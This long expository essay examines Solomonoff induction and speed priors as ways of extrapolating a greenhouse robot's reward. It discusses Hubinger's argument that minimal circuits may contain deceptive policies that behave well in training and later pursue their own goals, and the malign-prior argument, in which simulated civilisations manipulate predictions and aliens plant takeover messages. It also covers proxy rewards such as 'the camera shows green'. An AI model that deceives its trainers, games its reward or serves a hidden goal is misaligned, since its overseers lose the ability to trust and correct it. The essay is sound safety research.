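Ebtekar and colleagues measure how accessible something is from an "information vantage point", meaning all the information someone already has, rather than how simple it is in an absolute sense. In their example, the full text of *Hamlet* is long, and a compressed file is shorter. A reader with an internet connection needs only one line with the address of a copy, and a reader who knows the play by heart needs only the words "Text of Hamlet".

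Formally, the vantage point is a universal computer that can look up data in an unlimited store q. The prior M^q(x) is the probability that this computer prints x when its program is generated by coin tosses. If q contains an interpreter for some language, a program can use that language by giving the interpreter's address, so the choice of the original computer matters much less. Designers can store both A and B instead of choosing between them.

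The main theorem compares M^q with any rival predictor whose code is p. Let L be total log loss, and let I_q(p : x) be the number of bits that p saves in predicting x for someone who already has q:

I_q(p : x) = log M^(p,q)(x) − log M^q(x),

where M^(p,q) is the prior of someone who has both p and q. For every sequence x,

L(M^q, x) − L(p, x) ≤ I_q(p : x) + a constant,

and the constant depends only on the underlying computer. The proof is short:

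1. Someone who has p can run it, so M^p includes p's predictions with a fixed weight. The left-hand side is therefore at most log M^p(x) − log M^q(x), plus a constant.
2. Adding and subtracting log M^(p,q)(x) splits this into I_q(p : x) minus I_p(q : x), where the second term is what q would save someone who already has p.
3. Extra information can always be ignored, so the second term is at least zero, up to a constant. Dropping it leaves the bound.

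A rival can beat M^q by a wide margin only if its code contains information about x that q lacks, for example because the answers were written into it. A companion theorem shows that a short program cannot generate much of this information. If a program of r bits uses q and random numbers to write a predictor, the predictor's expected advantage over M^q is at most about r bits. Ebtekar and colleagues infer that no realistic method predicts substantially better than M^q.

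This is the best available answer to the problem of the language, and it is a good one for prediction. It gives a reason to favour some programs, namely that people could actually have found them. It also explains why the gruesome machine seems wrong to us, because our store of information contains many short routes to "green" and few to "grue".

It helps less with rewards. A store that holds the designers' textbooks and software gives "healthy plant" a short description, as language B does. But it also gives short descriptions to "green pixel" and "the key that someone pressed", so the ranking depends on how many bits it takes to locate each definition in the store. Picking one file out of a thousand takes about 10 bits, and one out of a billion about 30. This 20-bit difference equals the camera's lead in language A, so where a definition is stored could determine what the robot values.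 In a related remark, Ebtekar and colleagues say that an imaginary library of all possible books would be useless unless its layout gave some books a privileged place, because directions to a book would otherwise be as long as the book itself.

Like the earlier loss bounds, the theorem covers only x, the data that arrive, so it gives no reason to prefer either of two rewards that predict x equally well.

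By the companion theorem, if M^q gets the muddy lens wrong, a cleverer rule that the designers could write in a few bits from the same store would not, on average, do much better. To fix the error, they have to add information about the disputed cases, either as labels or as a statement of what the labels mean. A statement takes less information, since a stored note that reads "1 means that the plants are healthy" shortens the description of the intended reward. But the procedure still has to treat the note as a definition of the reward, and the competing definition "whatever the person who wrote the note would have pressed" is only a few words longer.

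## What cannot be computed, and what approximations do instead

The procedure for extrapolating rewards starts by running every program on every labelled situation, but some programs never stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether a program will stop. A search for the shortest reward function may therefore find a good candidate while thousands of shorter programs are still running.

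A computer can at least approximate K(x) from above. It runs all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and records the shortest one so far that has printed x. The length of the recorded program can only decrease, and it eventually equals K(x), but no algorithm can determine in general when this has happened.

### Why K is uncomputable

No cleverer method does better. The proof assumes that one exists and derives a contradiction:

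1. Suppose some program computes K(x) for every string x.
2. Build a larger program around it that goes through all strings in order of length, computes the complexity of each, and prints the first one whose complexity is greater than n. Such a string exists, because only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer.
3. The larger program consists of c bits of fixed instructions and the number n, which takes about 2 log2(n) bits to write in a prefix-free code.
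4. If c is 1,000 and n is 2,000, the larger program has about 1,022 bits. But it prints a string that no program of 2,000 bits or fewer can print.

Whatever c is, a large enough n leads to the same contradiction, so no program computes K.

The same argument applies to rewards. Suppose a program could find the length of the shortest consistent reward function for any list of labels. We could then search for the first list whose shortest consistent reward function is longer than 2,000 bits. Such a list exists, because there are more lists of 2,001 yes-or-no labels than there are programs of 2,000 bits or fewer. But "find that list and look up the situation in it" is a reward function consistent with the list, and it takes far fewer than 2,000 bits. This is a contradiction, so no program can find these lengths for every list.

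In the greenhouse, the designers may know that "the camera shows green" fits their labels and takes 280 bits. A 250-bit program may still be running on one of the labelled situations. If it stops with the right label, and fits the others too, it becomes the new shortest reward, and it may assign a different reward to the green plastic. For some sets of labels, the designers might be able to prove that no shorter program fits, but no method works for all of them. Gregory Chaitin showed that a fixed proof system can prove such lower bounds only up to some limit, if it proves only true statements. A program can search the system's proofs for one showing that some string has a complexity above n, and then print that string. Once n is well above the program's length, no such proof can exist, because the program would describe the string in fewer than n bits.

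### Predictions that settle without warning

The universal prior M can be approximated from below. A computer runs all programs in parallel and adds 2^(−length) whenever one finishes printing x, so its estimate of M(x) only rises. A prediction is harder to approximate, because it is the ratio M(xy)/M(x), and the estimates of both numbers are still rising. Suppose the programs found so far for a pump log x have a total weight of 0.010, of which 0.008 belongs to programs that continue with a 1. The estimated chance of a 1 is then 80%. If the computer next finds a program of weight 0.006 that continues with a 0, that estimate falls to 50%. Another program of weight 0.004 that continues with a 1 raises it to 60%.

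*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that these predictions are limit-computable and no better. We can stop the computation at any time and read off an answer, which will be close to the correct one if the computation has run for long enough, but nobody knows how long that is. If we leave programs that print only finitely many symbols out of M, the resulting prior isn't even limit-computable for some universal machines.

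Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof that no computation can approach the predictions from below. If one could, we could build a sequence by adding 1s until the rising estimate of the probability that the next symbol is 1 passes one half, then adding a 0 and repeating. The estimate must always pass one half eventually, because the predictor learns every computable sequence, including any that continues with 1s forever. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor gives 1 a probability above one half just before every 0. It therefore never learns the sequence, which is a contradiction. The proof works only if the estimates never fall, because an estimate that could fall might pass one half even if the true probability is lower.

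The weighted average of consistent rewards is also a ratio of two sums over programs. If the search finds "the plants are healthy" before "the camera shows green", the score for withered plants under green plastic is 0 at first and becomes 0.999999 once the search finds the camera program. A robot that must act by a deadline has to use the score available then.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

No computable predictor can learn every computable pattern, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 in a critique of Carnap's inductive logic. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by choosing, at each step, a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor never does better on it than a coin toss. For example, if a predictor always assigns 50% to each bit and we choose 0 whenever there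 is a tie, the sequence it can't learn is 0000...

This also proves that M is uncomputable. If M were computable, some program of L bits would generate its diagonal sequence, and M's total loss on that sequence would be at most about L bits. But M would lose at least one bit on every symbol.

Levin's version of the theory avoids the contradiction by widening the class of priors to all those that a computation can approach from below. M belongs to this class and does almost as well as any other member. But Sterkenburg proves that M's predictions cannot be approached from below. He adds that widening the class again, to all limit-computable predictors, doesn't help, because the diagonal argument works there too. Using M's provisional predictions doesn't help either, because someone has to decide when to stop improving each one. If a program makes that decision, the whole system is a computable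 predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

For rewards, suppose a supervisor labels situations one after another, and the intended reward always takes the value that the robot's rule considered less likely. If the rule is computable, so is this reward, and no number of labels will teach it to the robot. This reward is contrived because it depends on the robot's own guesses. Putnam's argument shows that no computable rule can learn every reward, but gives no reason to think a computable rule will fail on healthy plants.

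### Limits on length and time

The simplest way to make the universal prior computable is to limit the programs. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, define a prior for programs of at most L bits that run for at most s steps:

M_(s,L)(x) = the sum of 2^(−length(p)) over programs p of at most L bits whose output starts with x within s steps.

A computable approximation can limit the length of the programs, the number of steps each one runs, and the length of the output. As these limits grow, the resulting prior approaches M. Running every program of up to 40 bits for 1,000 steps takes about 2 × 10^15 steps in total, which is feasible. With a limit of 280 bits, there are more than 10^84 programs, too many to run.

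Levin found a way to avoid fixing the time limit in advance, by trading length against time. The quantity Kt adds the two:

Kt(x) = the smallest length(p) + log2 time(p) among programs p that print x.

Levin's search works in phases. In phase i, every program of length L up to i runs for 2^(i−L) steps, so a program finishes in the first phase whose number is at least its length plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time. A 10-bit program that needs 1,024 steps finishes in phase 20, as does a 15-bit program that needs 32. The first 20 phases take about 40 million steps in total. Unlike K, Kt is computable, because once the search finds a program whose length plus log running time is k, only finitely many programs could have a lower total, and each of them has a known time limit.

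Hutter's AIXItl applies similar limits to the agent AIXI. It considers policies whose programs are at most l bits long and run for at most t steps per decision. Each policy also outputs an estimate of its future reward, and AIXItl keeps only the policies that it can prove never overestimate this reward. It then follows the remaining policy with the highest estimate. A decision takes about t × 2^l steps, or about 10^18 for 40-bit programs that run for a million steps each.

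The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first speed prior in 2002, using the phases of Levin's search:

S_Fast(x) = the sum over phases i of 2^(−i) × the sum of 2^(−length(p)) over programs p that print x in phase i.

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that this amounts to giving each program a weight of 2^(−2 × length)/time, up to a constant factor. They propose a variant that counts length only once:

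S_Kt(x) = the sum of 2^(−length(p)) / time(p) over programs p that print x.

| Prior | Weight of a program of L bits that takes t steps | Computation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Universal prior | 2^(−L) | Uncomputable |
| With fixed limits | 2^(−L), or 0 beyond either limit | Finite, doubles with each bit allowed |
| S_Fast | 2^(−2L)/t, up to a constant factor | Exponential in the length of x |
| S_Kt | 2^(−L)/t | Doubly exponential in the length of x |

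The last two entries are upper bounds, for approximations of any chosen accuracy.

Speed priors still predict well when the data are easy to compute. Filan and colleagues prove that if a program generates a sequence in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the sequence's length), the number of mistakes either speed prior makes grows only with the logarithm of that length. S_Kt also has a guarantee for random data whose probabilities are easy to estimate. It is unknown whether S_Fast predicts such data well, because it counts program length twice, which adds a heavy penalty for every random bit.

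Neither prior is computable in polynomial time, by Putnam's diagonal argument. If one were, its diagonal sequence, in which every term differs from the prior's prediction, would be too. The prior would then have to learn a sequence that it always predicts wrongly, which is impossible.

### How a time penalty can favour the camera

Suppose the designers use the description language with a built-in instruction for "healthy plant", in which the intended reward takes 270 bits and "the camera shows green" takes 280. Length alone favours the intended reward by 1,024 to 1. But suppose that checking a plant's health means simulating its growth over the coming weeks, which takes about a trillion steps (2^40), while counting green pixels takes about a million (2^20). These lengths and times are invented.

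| Prior | Plants are healthy | Camera shows green | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal prior | 270 bits | 280 bits | 1,024 to 1 for the plants |
| S_Kt | 270 + 40 = 310 | 280 + 20 = 300 | 1,024 to 1 for the camera |
| S_Fast | 540 + 40 = 580 | 560 + 20 = 580 | About even |
| Limit of a billion steps | Excluded | 280 bits | Camera only |

More of the usual labels don't change these odds, because they multiply both running times by the same factor. But one reliable label on a muddy lens rules out the camera program. Under S_Kt, the intended reward then leads unless a quick patch such as "the picture is green or muddy" adds fewer than 10 bits to the camera program. Under the fixed limit, no label can restore the intended reward, so the robot can only move from one fast proxy to another.

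A time penalty helps if the proxy is slower to compute than the intended reward, as Christiano and colleagues hoped would be true of the human simulator. Which is slower depends on the task, and intended rewards that concern distant consequences are likely to be slow to compute.

### Penalising computation need not remove hidden goals

Some researchers hoped that a time penalty might also exclude deceptive programs, which behave well in training because this gets them selected, and later pursue a goal of their own. A deceptive program has to keep checking whether training is over, which takes time that an honest program doesn't need. Christiano asked in *Open question* (2018) whether the smallest circuit for a task is therefore always free of such programs. A circuit here is a network of logic gates without loops, and the smallest one uses the fewest gates. One possible proof would show how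 to remove the deceptive program and get a smaller circuit, but no efficient procedure can do this if the program is well enough disguised.

Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, argues that the answer is probably no:

1. Take a set of tasks so varied that the smallest circuit for all of them has to learn. For each task, it searches for a good policy and then runs it. The tasks might have the form "classify this image according to this training data".
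2. Suppose that on at least one of the tasks, the search finds a deceptive policy. This could happen if it looks for simple policies, since many simple programs are powerful optimisers with the wrong goal.
3. Combine the tasks into one large task that begins by picking one of them at random.
4. A circuit does well on the large task exactly when it does well on average over the set. The smallest circuit is therefore the same as before, and it sometimes runs the deceptive policy.

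The argument works because the penalty applies to the circuit as a whole, and nothing requires the circuit to apply the same penalty to the policies it searches through. The fastest way to search for a policy may therefore find one that isn't the fastest.

One commenter pointed out that the proof never uses any property of deception, and only shows that the question is equivalent for a set of tasks and for a single task. Another asked why the smallest circuit would search at all, when it could store the policies the search would find. Hubinger replied that a stored table grows with the number of tasks, while a learning algorithm stays about the same size. It would be surprising, for example, if a table could beat a general method for finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function. The commenter agreed about tables but still expected the smallest circuit to use good shortcuts for each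 kind of problem instead of a general search.

That disagreement is unresolved, so the argument doesn't establish that small circuits are deceptive. But it does show that a time penalty gives no guarantee for any system that has to learn new tasks after training, as people want a general assistant to do.

### Networks that imitate Solomonoff induction

Searching through programs is slow, but one can easily sample from the universal prior by feeding random bits to a universal computer and recording its output. Grau-Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained neural networks on such samples. A network with the lowest possible log loss would assign each symbol a probability equal to how often it follows the preceding symbols in the samples. With enough samples, these frequencies approach the prior's predictions, so the network would approximate Bayesian prediction without searching through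 programs.

They ran random programs in a language with seven instructions, for up to 1,000 steps and with outputs of up to 256 symbols. They trained five kinds of network in three sizes each, for 500,000 rounds of 128 sequences. Larger networks did better, and all of them had a lower loss than an upper bound for Solomonoff induction, which the researchers calculated from shortened versions of the programs behind the test data. But the bound is loose, and nobody can calculate the exact value. In a separate experiment on simpler random data, where the best possible predictor is known, the largest Transformers (the kind of network behind today's language models) matched it but failed on sequences four times as long as those in training. Transformers trained on the random programs also became slightly more accurate on 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

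Training never reaches the lowest possible loss, and *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) bounds the prediction error that results from a small shortfall. Let η be the network's extra log loss compared with the ideal mixture. The extra squared error in its predictions adds up to at most 0.69 × η when averaged over environments according to the prior, but it can be as large as about η × 2^K in a single environment of complexity K.

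The proof uses an opening sequence of symbols that has probability q under the training mixture but always occurs in one environment. A network that gives even odds on each of the next N symbols after this opening loses at most q × N bits on average. If q is 2^(−30) and η is 0.001, N can be more than a million. The network's average loss would then be almost perfect, even though its predictions would be useless for a million steps in that environment.

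The greenhouse robot has the same problem if muddy lenses are rare in its training. Li and Teng show that designers can solve this by giving the neglected kind of environment a fixed share of the training data. The guarantee then depends on that share and no longer on how rare the environment was. But the designers have to know which kind to add, just as they had to think of the muddy lens before they could label it. The description language matters too, because if the test environments follow a universal prior for a different language, the allowance for training error can grow by a factor of 4^c, where c is the invariance constant. Even for c = 20, that factor is about a trillion.

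Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that the ability of large language models to learn new tasks from a few examples may be a sign that they roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects this and tests an explicit search over short programs. The test uses 11,250 simple rules that each generate a binary sequence. The search is given 16 bits and has to predict the next 64, using descriptions limited to between 4 and 26 bits. It is compared with a small Transformer that isn't meant to represent a frontier language model, so the results can't settle how frontier models behave. They do show the scale at which exhaustive search is practical. Going from 26 bits to the 280 bits of "the camera shows green" multiplies the number of possible programs by about 10^76.

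### Neth's dilemma

The two main problems with Solomonoff induction are that its prior depends on the description language and that the prior is uncomputable. Defenders reply to the first that different universal priors converge as data come in, and to the second that people can use computable approximations. Neth argues that they can't give both answers, because the approximations need not converge.

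Putnam's argument shows that every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable infinite sequence. Another computable prior may give that sequence a positive probability, in which case the convergence theorem doesn't apply, because it requires the two priors to agree about what is possible. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart showed in 2018 that a prior that allows something another rules out must also give some probability to the two moving toward complete disagreement as they are updated on the same evidence.

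Two crude priors show how this happens. Anna thinks that every bit is a fair coin toss. Ben gives that hypothesis a probability of one half and the other half to endless zeros. After ten zeros, Ben is 99.9% sure that the zeros will never end, and each further zero makes him more confident. Anna gives endless zeros a probability of zero no matter how many zeros she sees.

If we accept only approximations that agree about which sequences are possible, they will all rule out some of the same computable sequences before any data arrive, though the universal prior was supposed to rule out none. The alternative is to keep the exact prior, which has the convergence property but which nobody can compute.

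An anonymous referee suggested a solution: a person could adopt the uncomputable prior as their real beliefs and use approximations only to work out and report them. Neth doubts this is possible, because any physical agent can probably represent and act on only a computable prior. The suggestion would also be little help in building a robot, because the robot's behaviour depends on the approximation it runs.

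The convergence reply already fails for rewards, and uncomputability adds a choice of approximation that the labels can't correct either. Two teams using the same language and labels can still disagree about the plastic if only one penalises running time.

### Whether an uncomputable ideal can guide anyone

Solomonoff thought that algorithmic probability, though uncomputable, could serve as a "gold standard" for systems that make predictions. Philosophers also study norms of rationality that no real person can fully satisfy. Ebtekar and colleagues similarly defend Solomonoff induction as the formal optimum for a reasoner with unlimited computing power. They think there is evidence that frontier AI systems roughly approximate it, so it may help explain why those systems generalise as well as they do.

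Sterkenburg answers that calling a system an approximation of Solomonoff induction gives almost no information about it, because any computable method counts as one under some choice of universal machine and limits on its programs. Someone told to "approximate the ideal" still doesn't know which of the infinitely many universal priors to aim for, or which approximations will work better in the near future. No computable approximation can learn every computable pattern, which is the property that made the ideal attractive. The remaining advice is to consider as many hypotheses as possible, and Sterkenburg doubts that the mathematics was needed to reach it.

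Ebtekar and colleagues partly answer this by measuring length from the information people already have, which narrows the choice of prior. They have no similar way to determine how close an approximation is. An engineer can calculate the highest efficiency that physics allows a heat engine and measure how far a real engine falls short, but the designers of the greenhouse robot have no such figure. If the robot would replant the bed under one approximation and lay the plastic under another, the designers can give both approximations more computing time, but there is no general method for determining when the answers have stopped changing.

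## The argument that the universal prior is malign

The unintended rewards discussed so far, such as "the camera shows green", are short programs that happen to fit the labels. But the universal prior includes every program, and some programs simulate entire worlds. If intelligent beings evolve in such a world, they may realise that the program's output contributes to someone else's predictions, and choose that output to suit themselves. A program that fits past data because its inhabitants want to influence those predictions is a manipulative hypothesis. The prior is malign if manipulative hypotheses carry enough weight to steer important predictions.

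An early version of the argument concerned people instead of cameras. In the 2011 essay *Hazards for formal specifications*, Christiano discussed attempts to define a person as the simplest program that reproduces the person's behaviour. A much more powerful agent might be simulating that person. If this agent could also alter the person's surroundings, it could control the results of the experiment used to define the person, without the person noticing. Other measures of complexity might solve some of these problems, but Christiano saw no general solution.

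Christiano's 2016 blog post *What does the universal prior actually look like?* extends the worry to data of any kind. In its example, someone builds a camera for an AI system, updates the universal prior on the bits it records, and uses the predictions to make economically significant decisions. Christiano thought simulated civilisations trying to influence such decisions would probably make up the largest part of the prior. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, retells the argument with examples and rough estimates.

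In *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, Yudkowsky (2016) credits Christiano with noticing the security problem and names Rolf Nelson as a forerunner. Nelson suggested that a friendly AI could use simulations to influence a hostile one. Christiano replied, in the discussion on Arbital, which also hosts the article, that the issue had been clear to many people earlier.

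### The premises

The argument has five premises:

1. Some very short programs simulate worlds in which intelligent life evolves.
2. In some of these worlds, the inhabitants want to influence other worlds and can spare the resources to try.
3. They work out who uses a universal prior, in which description language, and for which decisions.
4. They find an output rule that reads data from a part of their world they can control. They make that part reproduce the data the user has already seen, and change it when an important decision depends on the next prediction.
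5. The whole program can be shorter than the shortest honest program, meaning one that simulates the user's own world and reads off what the user's camera records.

If all five are true, updating on past data doesn't remove the manipulative hypothesis, because that hypothesis has fitted the data as well as the honest program has. Even if it is three bits longer than the honest program, it still has a ninth of their combined weight. The bound on total loss doesn't help either, because it doesn't limit when the losses occur.

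Xu supports the first premise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule based on how many of their neighbours are on. The shortest known program for the rule takes 6 bytes in a suitable programming language. Xu allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern in an eight-by-eight block and 2 bytes for an output rule such as "read this cell at this interval", which makes 16 bytes, or 128 bits, in total. The starting pattern is the weakest part of this estimate. Xu points to a ten-cell pattern that grows forever and a twelve-cell pattern that copies itself in a variant of the game, but neither is anything like intelligent life. Xu therefore gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes for the total. The world can run for as long as evolution takes, because the universal prior doesn't penalise running time.

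In the second premise, the inhabitants want access to resources in other worlds. Xu's extreme case is a user who relies on the prior to decide what program to write and run next. The inhabitants could get the user to run a program that serves their values, or even one that contains copies of themselves. Not every civilisation has to want this. If one in a thousand does, singling one out adds only about 10 bits to the description length.

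The third premise requires the inhabitants to have a good theory of their own physics. If their physical laws are very simple, they can infer that programs simulating their world have noticeable weight in some universal priors. They can then study what other civilisations are likely to compute, and for what purpose.

Xu illustrates the fourth premise with our own universe. Some program simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, outputs a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. By moving iron on and off the Moon, we could make that program output any message we liked. The program is too long to have much influence, so people who wanted more would look for the simplest output rules they could control. In the Game of Life, these might read cells close to the starting pattern. The simplest of these rules would carry most of the weight, so a few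 small regions might provide most of the influence. The inhabitants decide when the output stops being accurate, so the program doesn't need an instruction for that.

### How a detour can be the shortest program

The fifth premise is the hardest to believe, because one would expect a program that simulates another world, whose inhabitants then reproduce our data, to be longer than one that produces the data directly. Xu uses an invented programming language, python^10, to show that the indirect program can be shorter.

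In python^10, programmers have to type every letter and digit ten times, except inside quotation marks. The command "print" therefore takes 50 characters. The command "exec", which runs quoted text as an ordinary Python program, takes 40, but the quoted program keeps its normal length. Printing "Hello, world!" takes 67 characters directly and 66 with "exec". Each further letter of code adds ten characters to a direct program but only one to a program inside "exec", so nearly all the shortest programs in python^10 are ordinary Python programs inside an "exec" command. If python^10 had security features that Python lacks, these programs would bypass them.

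A simulated world might serve as "exec". Xu considers four programs that predict what a person will type next. The first simulates the person's immediate surroundings, the second the entire Earth, the third our universe from the beginning, and the fourth a different universe in which someone simulates ours. The third may be shorter than the first, because the universe probably began in a much simpler state than the person's surroundings are in now. It does far more computation, but that doesn't affect its weight in the prior. If a different universe has even simpler laws, and its inhabitants have a reason to simulate ours, the fourth program may be the shortest.

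The example shows that a detour can make a program shorter, but not that this one does. We can count the characters in python^10, but for worlds we have to estimate how long each part of the program is.

### Counting the bits

Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, calls the user's universe Predictoria and the simulators' universe Adversaria. Wyeth quotes a comparison by the forum contributor Wei Dai, who assumes for simplicity that both universes follow the same deterministic laws, P, from different starting conditions:

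honest program = K(P) + K(start of Predictoria | P) + K(pointer to the planet)

simulation program = K(P) + K(start of Adversaria | P) + K(pointer to the simulation)

Here K(a | b) is the length of the shortest program that outputs a when given b. The pointers are output rules, which locate the relevant data in each universe. Adversaria's computers and plans don't appear in the second line because they develop from the starting conditions without further description. If the starting conditions and pointers are about as long in both lines, one simulation has about as much weight as the real Predictoria. Adversaria might run a trillion simulations. If each is as easy to locate as the planet itself, together they would outweigh the original by a trillion to one.

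Dai also explains how the simulators could keep their influence. Once a simulation diverges from the real history, they can stop it and use its computers for a new one that matches everything Predictoria has observed since. Their combined weight then doesn't have to fall as Predictoria collects more data.

Wyeth at first rejected the argument because the simulators' pointer must also specify Predictoria's planet. If picking out the planet takes as many bits from inside Adversaria as from outside, the simulators gain nothing, and the honest program is shorter by the number of bits needed to specify Adversaria. To see what could change this, suppose someone uses the universal prior to predict the greenhouse camera's record. The lengths in the table are invented, and the simulators' physics is simpler than ours.

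| What the program specifies | Honest program | Simulators who imitate any data | Simulators who imitate only data behind important decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | 150 bits | 80 bits | 80 bits |
| Starting conditions | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Where to read the output | 350 | 30 | 30 |
| The decision to interfere | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Which data to imitate | 0 | 550 | 360 |
| Total | 550 | 710 | 520 |

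The longest part of the honest program is the pointer, which specifies one camera at one time. Picking out one cubic metre and one second from the history of the observable universe takes roughly 330 bits. The simulators' output rule is much shorter, since they can choose a simple place to write their data. But they also have to choose this camera's record over all the others they could write, and the bits that specify this choice count as part of their program.

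In the middle column, the simulators choose data in proportion to its probability under the universal prior. The camera's record has a probability of about 2^(−550), so choosing it takes 550 bits, as many as the honest program needs in total. The simulators also need 160 bits for their own world and plans, so they lose by 160 bits, much as Wyeth first thought.

### The anthropic update

The simulators can restrict themselves to imitating data that someone feeds into a universal prior to make an important decision. They have no reason to imitate what a camera would record inside a star or a dust cloud, because nobody uses the universal prior to make decisions there. Xu and Christiano call this restriction the anthropic update, after anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that an observer is in a position to ask the question.

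The number of bits saved depends on how rare such data are. Suppose they have a total probability of 2^(−190) under the universal prior and include the greenhouse record. If the simulators ignore everything else, the record's share of their attention rises by a factor of 2^190. The choice then takes 360 bits instead of 550, and the full program is 520 bits long. This is 30 bits shorter than the honest program, so it gets about a billion times as much weight.

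In general, let H be the length of the honest program, C the cost of the simulators' world and their decision to interfere, and S the number of bits that selection saves. The manipulative program then has a length of

C + H − S,

so it is shorter than the honest one exactly when S is greater than C. H drops out of the comparison. A more complicated camera or a more obscure planet makes both programs longer by the same amount, unless it also changes how much selection saves.

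Xu estimates two parts of S. The simulators can concentrate on users whose description language gives the simulators' own world a short program. Perhaps one universe in a million to one in a billion uses such a language, which saves 20 to 30 bits. Perhaps one decision in a thousand is important, which saves another 10. Together these savings wouldn't offset the 128 bits of Xu's Game of Life world. But they leave out what is probably the largest saving, which comes from ignoring places where nobody uses a universal prior. In the table, S might consist of 25 bits for the language, 10 for importance and 155 for ignoring these places.

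Xu's other estimate is much more favourable to the simulators. Xu guesses that it takes at least a megabyte, or eight million bits, to specify that someone is using the universal prior, in a particular language, for an important decision. A few hundred bits for a simulated world would hardly matter by comparison. Xu admits that this guess is somewhat circular. It also can't settle the comparison alone, because the manipulative program saves those bits only if its inhabitants can find such decisions by reasoning about other worlds.

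The choice of description language also matters here. A language that gives some simple world an especially short description lowers C for that world's inhabitants and gives them a reason to concentrate on the language's users. Designers who chose a language because it made "healthy plant" easy to express would not know which worlds they had favoured.

An honest program could in principle make the same selection, but it would have to contain definitions of a decision, importance and the prior itself, while the simulators work these out after their world is running. Solomonoff induction doesn't make the selection on its own, because it doesn't assume that its data come from a place with a computer or an observer in it. Wyeth changed sides mainly for this reason. We know that anyone predicting our universe from inside must be part of it, but the universal prior treats a robot's camera as one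 place among others. Since intelligent life spreads throughout Adversaria, Wyeth expects the concept of intelligence to take few extra bits there, and having that concept makes our planet much easier to find. Wyeth isn't sure that this saves more bits than specifying Adversaria's physics takes, and guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

Christiano's 2016 post gives a reason why simulators who select in this way would be hard to beat. Let q be the distribution of all the data that feed into important decisions made with the prior. If data come from q, no predictor has a lower expected log loss than q. So simulators who draw from q predict at least as well, on average, as anything else in the prior. They can still do worse than a rival in a particular greenhouse. Before any data arrive, they have a combined weight of 2^(−160), against 2^(−550) for the honest program. The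 camera's record then rules out all simulators who imitated something else, which reduces the group's weight by a factor of 2^360. The argument succeeds in the greenhouse only because the group started with more than 2^360 times the honest program's weight.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* argues that redesigning induction to make the anthropic update itself would allow a different attack. In its example, people want to predict what someone will write after thinking for a year in a sealed room. Aliens guess the data that these people will feed into their predictor. They then build many predictors and give them the same data, followed by a message that would let the aliens take over. Most predictors with this history now belong to aliens, so a predictor that takes its own situation into account should expect the alien message. The attack doesn't require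 simulations, because aliens with many galaxies could build physical "zoo" Earths and use nanobots to change what the person in the room writes.

### Why rewards are more exposed than predictions

A manipulative program loses influence when people can check its false predictions. Suppose it leads the honest program by 30 bits, and at a critical moment it gives the true outcome a probability of only 2^(−40), while the honest program predicts that outcome with certainty. Once people see the outcome, the manipulative program is 10 bits behind and has lost nearly all its influence. Its inhabitants can therefore make very few false predictions, and have to save them for cases where one is enough. The sealed room is such a case, because people act on the prediction a year before they can check it.

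A participant in an Arbital discussion made a similar point about an AI system that suspects it is in a simulation. If the system makes only a few errors for this reason, and people correct them, the total damage is limited. But the participant warned that every prediction system might make its errors at the same time, and that each error would last until a person intervened. Designers would still have to make sure that a few simultaneous errors couldn't be catastrophic.

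When a reward is extrapolated, the data may never expose a manipulative program's false values. Such a program could copy the description of each situation into a part of its simulated world that the inhabitants watch, and read the reward from another part. The inhabitants return 1 for healthy plants with a green picture, 0 for withered plants with a brown one, and the correct value for anything else the designers are likely to label. For a situation in which the robot builds a certain machine, they might return 1 because the machine serves their own plans. The program loses no weight for false values in situations that nobody ever labels, whereas a program that predicts camera pictures loses weight for each false prediction that someone checks.

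Limiting rewards to between 0 and 1 doesn't prevent this, because a manipulative program with most of the weight can still assign any reward in that range. Asking for more labels helps if the designers happen to ask about the machine. A system that chooses its questions by looking for disagreement among the leading programs might find this case, if the honest reward still has enough weight to be among them.

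The inhabitants may also find labels easier to imitate than a camera's record. The program for "the plants are healthy" has to contain a definition of health, while intelligent beings who see a picture of tomato leaves might work out what a grower would want. Suppose their world and plans take 160 bits as before, the rule that shows them each situation takes 20, and guessing what the designers' labels mean takes 50. The total is 230 bits, less than the 280 for "the camera shows green". These numbers are invented too, and the 50 bits for guessing could be far too low. But the situation descriptions are an input, so the information they give the inhabitants doesn't add to the program's length.

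Christiano's plan to define a goal through a virtual person has the same weakness, because a manipulative program only has to reproduce the brain record. Nobody has observed the virtual person's period of reflection, so at the end of it the program's inhabitants could return whatever number they wanted the AI system to maximise.

Learning a reward from behaviour doesn't avoid the problem. A commenter on *Some problems with making induction benign* argued that an agent that already has the right utility function could escape it. Even if the agent thinks it is probably one of the aliens' copies, it may act as though it were on the original Earth, because it can have much more impact there. But if the agent has to infer its utility function by watching a human teacher, as in inverse reinforcement learning, the aliens can change what it thinks the teacher wants by changing what it predicts about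 the teacher. Another participant agreed that inverse reinforcement learning only moves the problem to another level.

In the greenhouse, the robot might watch a gardener water the tomatoes for ten years. One hypothesis is that the gardener is a person who wants healthy plants. Another is that the gardener is part of a simulation and behaves identically for those ten years, but would later choose to build the aliens' machines. The commenter noted that each observation for which the two hypotheses make different predictions counts against the malicious one. Attackers would therefore make the predictions differ only late, so that no practical period of passive observation could tell the hypotheses apart.

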